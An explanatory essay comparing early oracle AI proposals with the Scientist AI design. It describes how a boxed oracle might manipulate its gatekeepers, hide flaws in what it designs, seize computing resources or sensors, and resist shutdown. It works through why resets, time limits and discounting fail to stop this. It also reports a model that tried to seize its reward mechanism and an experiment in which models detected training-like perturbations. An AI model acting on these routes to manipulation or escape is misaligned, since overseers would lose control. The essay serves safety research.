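# Scientist AI and the older oracle AI proposals: which objections the newer design answers

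## What an oracle AI is and why its proposers thought it dangerous

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence, usually imagined as far more capable than any human, that affects the world only by answering questions. People decide what to do with the answers. AI safety researchers have regularly proposed the idea because it seems to offer a superhuman machine's knowledge without giving the machine any power to act. According to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name.

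The fullest early analysis is Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a question-answering system that explains and predicts and has no goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then gave a formal argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe the older oracle work as an attempt to contain an already finished superintelligence, whereas they want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. How much that helps depends on why oracles were thought dangerous.

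### The machine that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind

In the shorter companion paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong contrasts the oracle with two more alarming kinds of AI. A "genie" tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign" acts on goals of its own. A genie asked to cure a disease would produce a cure by whatever means it found. An oracle would only describe a drug, which chemists could then examine, test or reject. That human step is most of the oracle's appeal. Some dangers remain, since an owner might use the answers selfishly and some answers are hazardous whoever has them, but the machine itself appears harmless.

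Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed very little about how an oracle AI would work, since nobody could tell which line of research would produce one. They supposed that it would run on one physical substrate of limited size, such as a computer, which its operators could isolate. They supposed that the operators could easily switch it off, reset it and restart it, which would let them wipe it between questions. They also supposed that its background knowledge would sit in a separate read-only module that the operators could connect or detach, which would let them choose what it knew. This last assumption has held up worst, because a large language model stores its knowledge in the same numerical weights it uses to reason, and nobody can remove all the knowledge and keep the reasoning.

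They also pictured an AI as two parts, an intelligence module and a utility function. The utility function assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, and the intelligence module searches for ways to make that number as high as possible. They thought the parts could vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any aim, decent or not. In a footnote, they added that a motive picked at random would be bad for people, because people care about survival, autonomy, pleasure, company and many other things at once, and a random motive would leave most of them out.

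Bengio and colleagues define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree, depending on how intelligent the system is, how strongly goals direct its behaviour, and what its "affordances" are, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances. An oracle has a few, because people act on its answers. If it also has a utility function, as the 2012 paper assumes, it is an agent that can affect the world only through its readers.

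### What could go wrong

An oracle might seek resources to become more accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that every oracle will be driven by goals. In LessWrong's summary of the argument, very few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so it needs some process to select them, and that process in effect has the goal of selecting correct beliefs. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might work out that it could answer better if it turned all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. The contestable step is the inference that a system that selects beliefs would also act on the world to improve the selection. A pocket calculator also picks the right answer out of many wrong ones, and no one worries that it will seek more computing power. Yudkowsky would presumably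 reply that a superhuman oracle, unlike a calculator, must know there is a world outside it.

An oracle might also manipulate people through its answers, which security specialists call social engineering. Armstrong thought this was the boxed machine's most dangerous tool and its fastest route to power. He reports informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and other people played its gatekeeper, with a reward of $10 if they kept him in. He talked his way out in three of five attempts. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence of how a trained guard would behave when much more was at stake. But Yudkowsky was only human, and Armstrong asks his readers to imagine the AI as a committee of extremely persuasive people who think at high speed and never fall out with one another. Such an AI could offer a gatekeeper an end to poverty or disease, and an altruist might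 be the easiest person to persuade. It could also hide a flaw in a technology it had designed, or make itself so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

An oracle's internal computation might also be dangerous, even if the oracle never gave an answer. To predict how a person or another AI would behave, it might simulate them in such detail that the simulation was itself a mind, with interests the oracle's makers had ignored or aims they had reason to fear.

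### Three families of control

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the possible precautions into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances. The companion paper covers the same categories more briefly.

Capability control restricts what the oracle can do and find out, whatever its goals. Physical controls might include keeping the machine in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, denying it anything with moving parts, surrounding it with explosives and burying it all in a concrete bunker. Armstrong prefers simple precautions to clever ones, since an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't break down a wall without moving parts. Other controls limit information. Operators can restrict the output to a few permitted answers, reset the machine after each run, or run it inside layers of simulated computers so that it is unsure which level is real.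 Armstrong rates restricting the input as less useful, because a superintelligence could infer a huge amount from the questions alone, and its operators couldn't know how much they had revealed.

Motivational control tries to give the oracle aims that make it safe. Its methods include hand-written rules, an explicit utility function, and reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward good behaviour and hope that the right motive forms. Armstrong notes that teaching a machine to be safe through reward is much easier than writing a utility function with the same effect, but verifying that a machine follows a written function is much easier than finding out what motives reward has produced. Rules are difficult to specify because even "Stay in the box" requires a definition of the thing that must stay, which has to cover the machine, copies of its code, slightly altered copies, different code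 that behaves alike, and any collection of subprograms that would add up to the same oracle. A workable rule also needs a definition of time, because an oracle free to redefine its own chronology could redefine much else. Armstrong still thought that this family of methods had the most to gain from further work. A complete solution would amount to a friendly AI, one that reliably does no harm, and even a partial one would help.

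Checks and balances aim to catch an oracle's bad behaviour early, without limiting its powers or changing its motives. If the operators ask only questions that they could solve themselves given time, they can check a random sample of the answers. They have to choose the sample after the oracle has replied, or it might behave well only on the test questions. If a thousand sampled answers were all correct, the operators could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 0.3 per cent. This is reassuring about ordinary error but less so about a single well-placed lie. Operators might also put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one. Or they might leave a forbidden prize within reach and watch whether the oracle takes it. Armstrong thinks such a trap is worth setting during early development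 but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise it.

### A discouraging survey and a smaller problem

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found reviewing ways to control an oracle AI "generally discouraging". Boxing is always worth doing but never sufficient, and the other methods either have gaps or depend on definitions nobody can yet write. Armstrong is blunter in the companion paper, saying that a superintelligent AI could in no way count as safe merely because it is boxed.

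Yet they also held that making an oracle accurate and keeping it contained are strictly simpler problems than making AI safe in general. Armstrong argues that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want a "safe" autonomous AI to carry their own values, which differ and take a long time to describe. All of them would accept the same safe oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest full description of a thing, to suggest that the oracle problem is smaller by many orders of magnitude, though he adds that readers need not take this too literally.

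The argument's defenders could say that anyone able to build a safe autonomous AI could presumably also build a safe oracle, but that the reverse doesn't follow.

 

The relative claim is therefore hard to dispute, but it is only limited reassurance. A short description can still be very hard to build into a machine, and Armstrong's own list of what "stay in the box" must cover shows how quickly a short description can grow.

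Bengio and colleagues describe earlier proposals as "containing" a finished superintelligence. That is a fair summary of capability control, but it is less fair to motivational control, which already tried to settle the oracle's goals. The 2012 paper did not have a worked-out way to train a system without any aims regarding the world, since it assumed from the beginning that an AI has a utility function.

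### What it means for an oracle to answer accurately

Most questions worth putting to an oracle have no certain answer, so an accurate oracle would usually return a probability. Suppose that a factory has 100 pumps and that 20 of them are faulty. Before looking at any particular pump, an engineer should put the chance of a fault at 20 per cent. This is the prior, the probability held before the evidence comes in. Now an alarm sounds on one pump. The alarm goes off for 90 per cent of faulty pumps and, by mistake, for 15 per cent of sound ones, which makes 18 faulty pumps and 12 sound ones. Of the 30 pumps with an alarm, 18 are faulty, so the chance of a fault is now 60 per cent. This is the posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule:

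0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.6

Scientist AI is meant to approximate a posterior of this kind, but over a vast number of statements instead of one pump. Bengio and colleagues call a system honest if it approximates the posterior and its answers are not influenced by the effects they will have. An honest system in this sense can still be wrong, because a bad prior or thin data will give a bad posterior.

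A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The logarithmic rule gives the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster placed on the actual outcome. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. Here is how an engineer who believes in the 60 per cent would fare, on average, with four different reports:

| Reported chance of a fault | Score if the pump is faulty | Score if it is sound | Expected score |
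|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.92 | −0.51 | −0.75 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 |

Reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, whatever that probability is. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the score is highest only at q = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper, and note that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

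Some plausible rules lack this property. If the engineer's mark were the probability placed on the actual outcome, the expected mark would be 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which rises until q reaches 100 per cent, so the engineer would do best by feigning certainty. Forecasting platforms avoid such rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome and is also strictly proper.

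All of this takes p, the chance of a fault, as given. An honest forecaster's expected score is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.67 when p is 60 per cent and −0.06 when it is 99 per cent, so the forecaster expects a better score when the outcome is more certain. The engineer can become more certain by opening the pump and looking inside, or by breaking it with a hammer, and the logarithmic rule gives the same score for both. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in 2025 when they warned that an oracle maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable.

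## How Scientist AI is to be trained and used

The engineer in the pump example could raise an expected score by breaking the pump, because the score depended on what happened to the pump afterwards. Scientist AI's designers plan to avoid this by training the system against a fixed body of evidence, so that nothing that happens after it answers can change its score.

To see how the design works, suppose a drug company announces in a press release that compound C lowers blood pressure, and a doctor later asks Scientist AI whether this is true. The compound comes from a passing example in Bengio and colleagues' formal argument, "compound C has property P". The press release, the doctor and the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

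### The press release becomes a record

Suppose a company claims in a press release that compound C lowers blood pressure. An ordinary language model trains on this text by learning to predict each next word. Every repetition of the claim makes the model more likely to continue "compound C" with "lowers blood pressure", whether or not the drug works. Scientist AI's designers would first rewrite the text as a record such as "On 3 March the company stated in a press release that compound C lowers blood pressure", which is true even if the company is mistaken or lying. They call this rewriting contextualization.

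In the formal argument, Bengio and colleagues allow only two kinds of record in the data. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said something, with the source, venue and time. Most text counts as a communication act by default. A reading from a blood pressure cuff can enter the data as a fact, but a company's conclusion from thousands of readings enters only as something the company said. Remarks that make no claim are also recorded this way, so "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'".

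In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text will repeat the claim, and each new copy makes the fault harder to correct. Training on contextualized text instead only teaches the model more about the people who make such claims.

The designers also want contextualization to keep the model from acquiring human motives. People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, and a model that learns to continue their text picks up those habits along with the facts. But to predict which press releases companies issue, the Predictor still has to model how companies talk. Bengio and colleagues claim that contextualized data keep all the information needed for ordinary next-word prediction, so a well-trained Predictor could reproduce a company's boasts if someone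 asked what the company would say next. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, therefore goes too far in *The Case for Scientist AI* when it says the Predictor never learns to imitate the goal-directed or deceptive patterns in human writing.

Contextualization gives a question about the drug a different form from a question about what people say about the drug. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask questions only in what they call "fact mode", the form reserved in the data for known information.

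The line between fact and report is hard to draw in practice. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although nobody measures it directly or proves it as a theorem, and elsewhere they would class published scientific theories as communication acts. Nearly every measurement in a medical journal also reaches the dataset as somebody's report. If the company's own table of trial results entered as measured fact, the company could add any result it liked to the evidence. If such tables entered only as claims, little outside mathematics and software would count as observed. The formal argument lists what contextualization has to achieve but gives no algorithm for it, so whoever builds the pipeline must make this choice. It says to expect rare errors and recommends checking data quality.

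### The truth of the claim becomes a hidden variable

The record leaves open whether compound C works. The designers represent the answer as a latent variable, a quantity that no record states and that the Predictor must infer from the records it has. Whenever a record shows someone asserting a claim, the training procedure has to include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations of the record. Here is how the probability might move as records come in:

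| Record | Its chance if C works | Its chance if C does not work | Probability that C works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% |
| The company issues the press release | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| A newspaper reprints the press release | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| An independent hospital reports a fall in blood pressure | 60% | 10% | 67% |

The press release adds only a little evidence, because companies often announce drugs that turn out not to work. The newspaper's reprint adds none, however many times it is repeated, because the newspaper would have run the announcement whether or not the drug worked. The hospital's report counts for more because a hospital would seldom see such a fall if the drug did nothing. The Predictor should be able to learn how reliable different sources are from the source, venue and date on each record, so nobody has to write a rule against trusting press releases.

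All this depends on the hidden variable representing the claim its words state. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, because facts help compress the data. One fact about compound C can account for the press release, the hospital's report and a column of cuff readings, whereas an explanation based on what people tend to say must treat each context separately. Facts also constrain one another, since compound C can't both work and fail to work, while accurate records can show two doctors contradicting each other. A learner looking for the shortest account of the data should therefore find facts useful.

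The Predictor might come to interpret "compound C lowers blood pressure" as something closer to "experts agree that compound C lowers blood pressure". The two readings would explain most of the same records and differ mainly where the experts are wrong, which is where an independent opinion would be most useful. Bengio and colleagues treat the correct reading as a premise that needs testing. They suggest giving the Predictor the claim in both forms, along with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. If it always assigned the same probability to the factual claim and to the claim about what people say, it would not be distinguishing between them.

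Blood pressure is a favourable case because the data contain measurements as well as opinions. No instrument measures whether a minister intended to mislead, and in the formal argument intentions are unobservable. The Predictor can at best infer a probability for claims about them.

### The training target

The 25 per cent that follows from the press release is a Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues write P₀ for the prior and Dₙ for a contextualized dataset of n records, so that the posterior is

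Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

The prior covers a very large set of causal models. Each is in effect a computer program that states how every fact depends on other facts and on chance, and a suitable prior would favour shorter programs. The Predictor, written Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. For the doctor, y is "compound C lowers blood pressure". Training minimises an objective J, which has to satisfy

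J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ

Like the strictly proper scoring rule that the engineer faced, J gives the best possible score to only one set of answers. But a scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened, whereas J measures distance from a posterior that would take far too much computing to calculate exactly.

J therefore has to expose mistakes without access to the right answers, and it is meant to do so by penalising inconsistency. Suppose the Predictor gives compound C a 10 per cent chance of working before it sees any evidence, and puts the chance of the press release at 90 per cent if C works and 30 per cent if it doesn't. Those figures imply a 25 per cent chance that C works, given the press release, so training would penalise an answer of 60 per cent. The proposal doesn't specify a formula for J, but it requires J to average over a wide range of questions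 and to give appreciable weight to questions about harm.

More computing power should bring Q closer to Pₙ, but bringing Pₙ closer to the truth requires more evidence. If the press release were the only relevant record, a perfectly trained Predictor would still answer 25 per cent even if compound C were an excellent drug. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues expected, because of the single optimum, that Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate as its computing power grew. They contrasted this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception.

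The formal argument focuses on confident mistakes. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it answers above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90 per cent, or below 5 per cent when the posterior is above 10 per cent. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training goes on, assuming that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior for the questions people will actually ask. Given that assumption, the proof takes a few lines. The hard part is establishing whether training does converge in this way, which only experiments can settle.

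### Which training signals the rule allows

J defines the result training should reach, and consequence invariance restricts how training may reach it. As stated informally in Bengio and colleagues' formal argument, the rule covers the objective, the procedure that updates the network, and the choice of which saved copy to keep. None of these may reward, penalise or rank a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired.

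For compound C, the rule lets the trainers penalise an answer of 60 per cent that conflicts with the Predictor's other answers. It forbids them to reward the answers that doctors liked best, which is roughly how companies now train chatbots. It also forbids the seemingly harmless practice of releasing two versions and, after a year, keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often. One version might have told investors that compound C would fail, leading them to withdraw their money so that the drug failed for lack of funds. Keeping that version would reward it for a failure it had helped to cause.

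The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Its trainers can penalise it for forecasts that differ from the posterior, but not for bringing about a future they dislike. If doctors later publish their experience with compound C, the trainers can add those reports, as ordinary records, to a larger dataset for a new training run.

Small choices in training can give a model a preference. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a classifier has no goal if its trainers use the ordinary logarithmic score, but acquires a preference if they count one class double. Suppose the question is whether compound C damages the liver, the posterior is 25 per cent, and the trainers count a missed danger twice. The expected score for reporting q when the true chance is p is then 2p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 2p/(1 + p), so the Predictor would score best by reporting 40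 per cent. Scientist AI's designers would leave the answer at 25 per cent and put the caution in the code that decides whether to release it.

Fornasiere and colleagues expect no goals to form because training starts and ends without any. They argue that a network with random initial settings has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, which are unlikely to arise by chance. The end point of training is an idealised scientist who cares only about understanding. The network could acquire a goal along the way, but consequence invariance removes the most obvious cause. A goal might still arise by accident, so Bengio and colleagues offer a separate bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

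It is not entirely clear how far the rule reaches. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues also exclude any feedback loop in which the results of deployment shape the selection of future Predictors. Read strictly, this would forbid developers from checking how the first version had fared before building the second, and from dropping a method that had led to disaster, as any responsible developer would. On a looser reading, developers may learn from experience as long as they don't use deployment results as a training signal, but their choices over many generations could then favour Predictors whose answers had pleasing effects. That pressure would be far weaker than reinforcement learning, since it would act through a few human decisions instead of millions of automatic updates, but it would still exist. Bengio and colleagues also define a stricter, mathematical form of consequence invariance,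 and they leave its exact relation to the informal rule for later work.

### The Explainer proposes and the Predictor judges

The Predictor can answer the doctor in one step, much as a person answers from intuition, but such answers may be incoherent or fail on unfamiliar questions. The Explainer is a trained model that proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to consider. For compound C, it might propose "The company's trial included a placebo group". Suppose the Predictor gives this a 50 per cent chance of being true. It then gives the drug a 40 per cent chance of working if there was a placebo group and a 10 per cent chance if there wasn't. The combined answer is

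0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

In a real case, the Explainer would propose several statements at once. The system would sample their truth values from the Predictor's probabilities, repeat this with other sets of statements, and average the results, because there are too many possible combinations to add up. The doctor could then read the statements alongside the average. The same procedure also trains the Predictor to judge facts that no record states, such as whether the company's claim is true.

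Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator, say that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful, untrusted prover.

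The laws of probability show that this is right in the ideal case. An exact posterior gives 25 per cent whichever intermediate statement one averages over. A biased Explainer might raise only embarrassing questions about the company's finances, but an exact Predictor would already have allowed for all the possible answers. The real Predictor, however, will be approximate, which is why the designers need the Explainer. A long run of one-sided questions might shift its answer, and an experiment could measure by how much.

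### The scaffold and the guardrail

The Predictor always returns a number. The scaffold, ordinary code that people can read and audit, selects the queries and controls whether the answers are passed on. Before it sends the doctor an answer, it uses the Predictor a second time as a guardrail. The guardrail estimates the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers specified in advance, first if the system releases the answer and then if it returns the symbol "noprediction" instead. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it, rather than returning "noprediction", would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

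In a toy example from LawZero, a user asks whether a set of steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of success. The guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm from releasing that figure, so the user gets "noprediction". LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm if the system stays silent, but if it were 1 per cent, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75. Answering the doctor's question about compound C might raise the chance that a patient comes to serious harm from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, an increase of 0.18 in log-odds. A threshold of 0.5 would block the toxin answer and release the medical one.

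A log-odds threshold allows a smaller absolute increase in the probability of a rare harm than of a common one. With a threshold of 0.5, a single answer can multiply the odds of harm by up to 1.65. That could make a one-in-a-million catastrophe about 1.65 times as likely, but it could raise the probability of a more common harm from 50 to 62 per cent. Small increases can also accumulate over many answers. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and they say that anyone who builds a real system will have to show how the limit on each answer adds up to the limit on all of them.

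The guardrail treats silence as the safe choice. That is reasonable in the toxin example, but a doctor treating a patient in an emergency may need the answer, and the proposal acknowledges that such settings need a separate analysis.

Someone must also define the harm H. Even "Stay in the box" proved hard to define in 2012, but Scientist AI's designers can describe the harm in ordinary language. The Predictor spreads its probability over the possible interpretations, so a dangerous one counts against release even if it isn't the most likely. This makes H easier to define, but a harm the designers forgot to describe still wouldn't trigger the guardrail.

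Besides answering doctors' questions, Scientist AI is meant to speed up research by human scientists, check the actions that other AI agents propose, and help people build even more capable AI with less risk (Bengio et al., 2025).

### From a paper without equations to a theorem

The proposal took this form over about seventeen months. The February 2025 paper, which deliberately contained no equations, described a system with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions. To keep forecasts from influencing events, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI to predict events in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no effect.

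In the March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues named contextualization and consequence invariance as the two key ingredients. Their world model is now implicit in the estimator rather than a separate part, and the generator extracts fragments of it as causal claims that people can inspect. They also changed the training questions. Instead of imagining that the AI is absent, the trainers would ask how probable an event would be if the estimator gave a specified answer, whatever it would really have said. They wrote that evaluating such questions accurately was still an open problem.

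LawZero released the formal argument on 2 July 2026, followed by a version dated 14 July. It turns the ingredients into definitions and numbered requirements, treats released answers as interventions in a causal model, and proves the bound on dangerous Predictors. It distinguishes between results that follow strictly from its definitions and claims that rest on arguments that can't yet be formalised. The safety theorem is one of the strict results, though it is only as informative as its assumptions, while the claim that Scientist AI is accurate is informal. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with no absolute guarantee.

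### How much of the older oracle remains

Bengio and colleagues would train the AI "within the box" instead of containing a finished one. But the 2012 paper dealt with an oracle's motives as well as its containment.

Consequence invariance rules out any reward that depends on the effects of the oracle's answers, a limit that the 2012 paper did not place on reinforcement learning. The difference would matter most if the box failed, because an oracle with bad motives could then act on them. A Predictor would not pose this risk if it had truly formed no preferences.

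In other ways the new design keeps more of the old confinement than its designers' description suggests. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and operators could likewise wipe the memory of an oracle proposed in 2012 between questions. The Predictor returns a probability with a fixed number of binary digits, which gives it little room to argue with a gatekeeper. The Explainer has more room to influence people, because users may read its sentences and the designers don't require it to be neutral. They rely on the Predictor to vet the Explainer's output. Fornasiere and colleagues say that they limit the system's affordances as well as its goals, and they credit earlier oracle research by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke for part of how they handle forecasts that affect the world.

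### What exists today

No known experiment has trained a full Predictor. The formal argument does not include an algorithm for contextualization or a settled formula for J, and Bengio and colleagues list tests of contextualization, the Predictor's caution and its grasp of language as future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale, but reported no results.

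LawZero's research page describes one experiment, on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activations while it processed a chosen sentence, either by masking some of them, which imitates a training technique called dropout, or by adding random noise. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to tell masking from noise after seeing examples in the prompt. One model, Qwen3-32B, could to some extent tell them apart without examples, and it did better when the disturbance was stronger.

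This matters because developers use dropout during training, so a model that can detect dropout might be able to detect when it is in training. That would be a problem for any safety argument that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use. The experiment is indirect evidence about Scientist AI, because it measured what ordinary language models can detect and did not test contextualization or the posterior target.

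LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the Canadian and German governments are providing 300 million Canadian dollars, and LawZero plans a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. In Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November 2026, Jonathan Barry still describes researchers at Mila, the Quebec institute where LawZero began, as building an honest AI.

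The first demonstrations may not test the design that the theorem covers. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that, at LawZero's launch, Bengio planned to start from open-source models, show that the method works, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. But the formal argument by Bengio and colleagues rules out starting the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, because the safety guarantees rely on its learning from contextualized data. They would accept experiments that retrain an existing model as evidence that the method improves safety and reasoning, but such a model would already have learned to imitate people, so a good result would not show that goals never form. Bengio also thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.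 To guard the strongest agents under the formal conditions, LawZero would have to train a Predictor from scratch up to their level.

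## An oracle that seizes resources to answer better

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried in 2012 that an oracle whose goal was accuracy would have a reason to take over outside resources and use them to build a better version of itself. More instruments and faster computers would help it give better answers, so it could seek them without disliking people or wanting power for its own sake. Bengio and colleagues wrote more generally in 2025 that subgoals such as self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal an agent starts with.

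To get resources outside its box, an oracle would have to exploit a security flaw or manipulate people into helping it. Its desire for resources still matters, because an oracle that wanted nothing outside its box would have much less reason to manipulate anyone.

### What an oracle gains from better sensors

Suppose that a government asks an oracle whether a volcano will erupt within a year, and that the present evidence puts the chance at 30 per cent. (The figures here are purely illustrative.) The oracle cares about its log loss, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so that lower is better. If it reports 30 per cent, it expects a loss of

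−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7) ≈ 0.61

Now suppose that the oracle could seize a network of satellites and ground sensors, and that their readings would move its estimate to either 95 per cent or 5 per cent. The two possible estimates have to average out at the present 30 per cent, so the oracle should expect to end at 95 per cent about 28 per cent of the time and at 5 per cent otherwise. Either way, its expected loss falls to

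−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

The oracle therefore expects to gain about 0.41 by seizing the sensors. The scoring rule scores its answers the same way whether it took the sensors or scientists lent them.

A risk of failure might not deter the oracle. Suppose that after a failed attempt the operators would cut it off and score it as if it had answered 50 per cent, a loss of 0.69. The attempt would still lower its expected loss if the chance of success were more than about 17 per cent. The exact figures don't matter much, because under any strictly proper scoring rule a forecaster expects to score better with informative evidence than without it. Whether the oracle would make the attempt depends on how much it would gain, what it would lose by trying, and whether it has any aims besides accuracy.

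In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that a leading AI developer had seen a trained model try and fail to take control of the mechanism that rewarded it. The model showed a similar motive, but this was not a test of an oracle.

### Resets, time limits and discounting

The remedies proposed at the time tried to reduce the oracle's incentive to seize resources. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the oracle after each answer, so that it would have no later questions to prepare for. An oracle that expected a thousand questions like the one about the volcano could gain about 410 from the sensors, and might spend years acquiring them. With a reset, it could gain only 0.41.

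But 0.41 is still a gain, so the reset removes the reward for long-term investment but not for quickly seizing resources before the oracle answers. The reset also works only if the oracle cares solely about its own present answer. If it also wants later oracles in the same box to be accurate, it has a reason to help them, perhaps by leaving notes or machinery for them to find.

The operators could also demand an answer within a minute, which would rule out slow plans. But nobody knows in advance how much a superhuman machine can do in a minute, and a tight limit would hurt accuracy most on the hard questions people want an oracle for. The limit also needs a definition of time that the oracle can't reinterpret, a difficulty Armstrong had already found with hand-written rules.

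Steep discounting would greatly reduce the value of later rewards to the oracle. Suppose that its reward is 1 minus its loss, and that the reward halves with each day that passes before it answers. Answering at once is worth 0.39. Answering after the seizure is worth 0.80 before the discount, so the seizure still gives the higher reward if the oracle can complete it within about 25 hours. A steeper discount shortens this time but doesn't reduce it to zero, and the designers would have to choose the rate without knowing how fast the oracle could work. They would also have to avoid discounting the log loss itself, because it is a penalty and the oracle would do best to put off answering forever.

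Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom didn't think methods like these were enough. Each method leaves the oracle with the goal of being accurate and tries to limit what it will do to achieve that goal.

### Why sensors would not help the Predictor

Scientist AI's designers change what counts as an accurate answer. The Predictor's target is the posterior given the data its trainers already hold, which for the volcano is 30 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say in their formal argument that they train it towards that posterior and "not to resolve uncertainty any further than that".

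A more confident answer would therefore be a mistake, even if it turned out to be right about the volcano. The designers haven't settled on a formula for the objective J, but one natural measure of the distance between an answer q and a posterior of 0.30 is

0.3 ln(0.3/q) + 0.7 ln(0.7/(1 − q))

This is the amount by which the expected log loss of answering q exceeds the 0.61 that an honest answer would incur. On this measure, the oracle's best strategy becomes a bad one:

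| Behaviour | Expected loss for an oracle that cares about the eruption | Distance from Scientist AI's target |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 30% on present evidence | 0.61 | 0 |
| Seizes the sensors, then answers 5% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Seizes the sensors, then answers 95% | 0.20 | 1.50 |

People can still give the Predictor new evidence. If volcanologists install the sensors themselves and put the readings into their question, the right answer might well be 95 per cent, because they are now asking what the readings imply. They can also add the readings to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it. The existence of the readings doesn't improve the present Predictor's score in either case. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that the current training run would not reward any attempt to manipulate how people collect future data.

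Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the attitude they want with two theories, A and B, that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would look for an experiment to decide between them. Scientist AI would only average over both, since, as Fornasiere and colleagues write, it "has no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world". For the volcano, theory A might be that magma is rising, which would make an eruption 50 per cent likely, and theory B that only hot water is moving, which would make it 10 per cent likely. The Predictor would report the average, 30 per cent, and its job would be finished.

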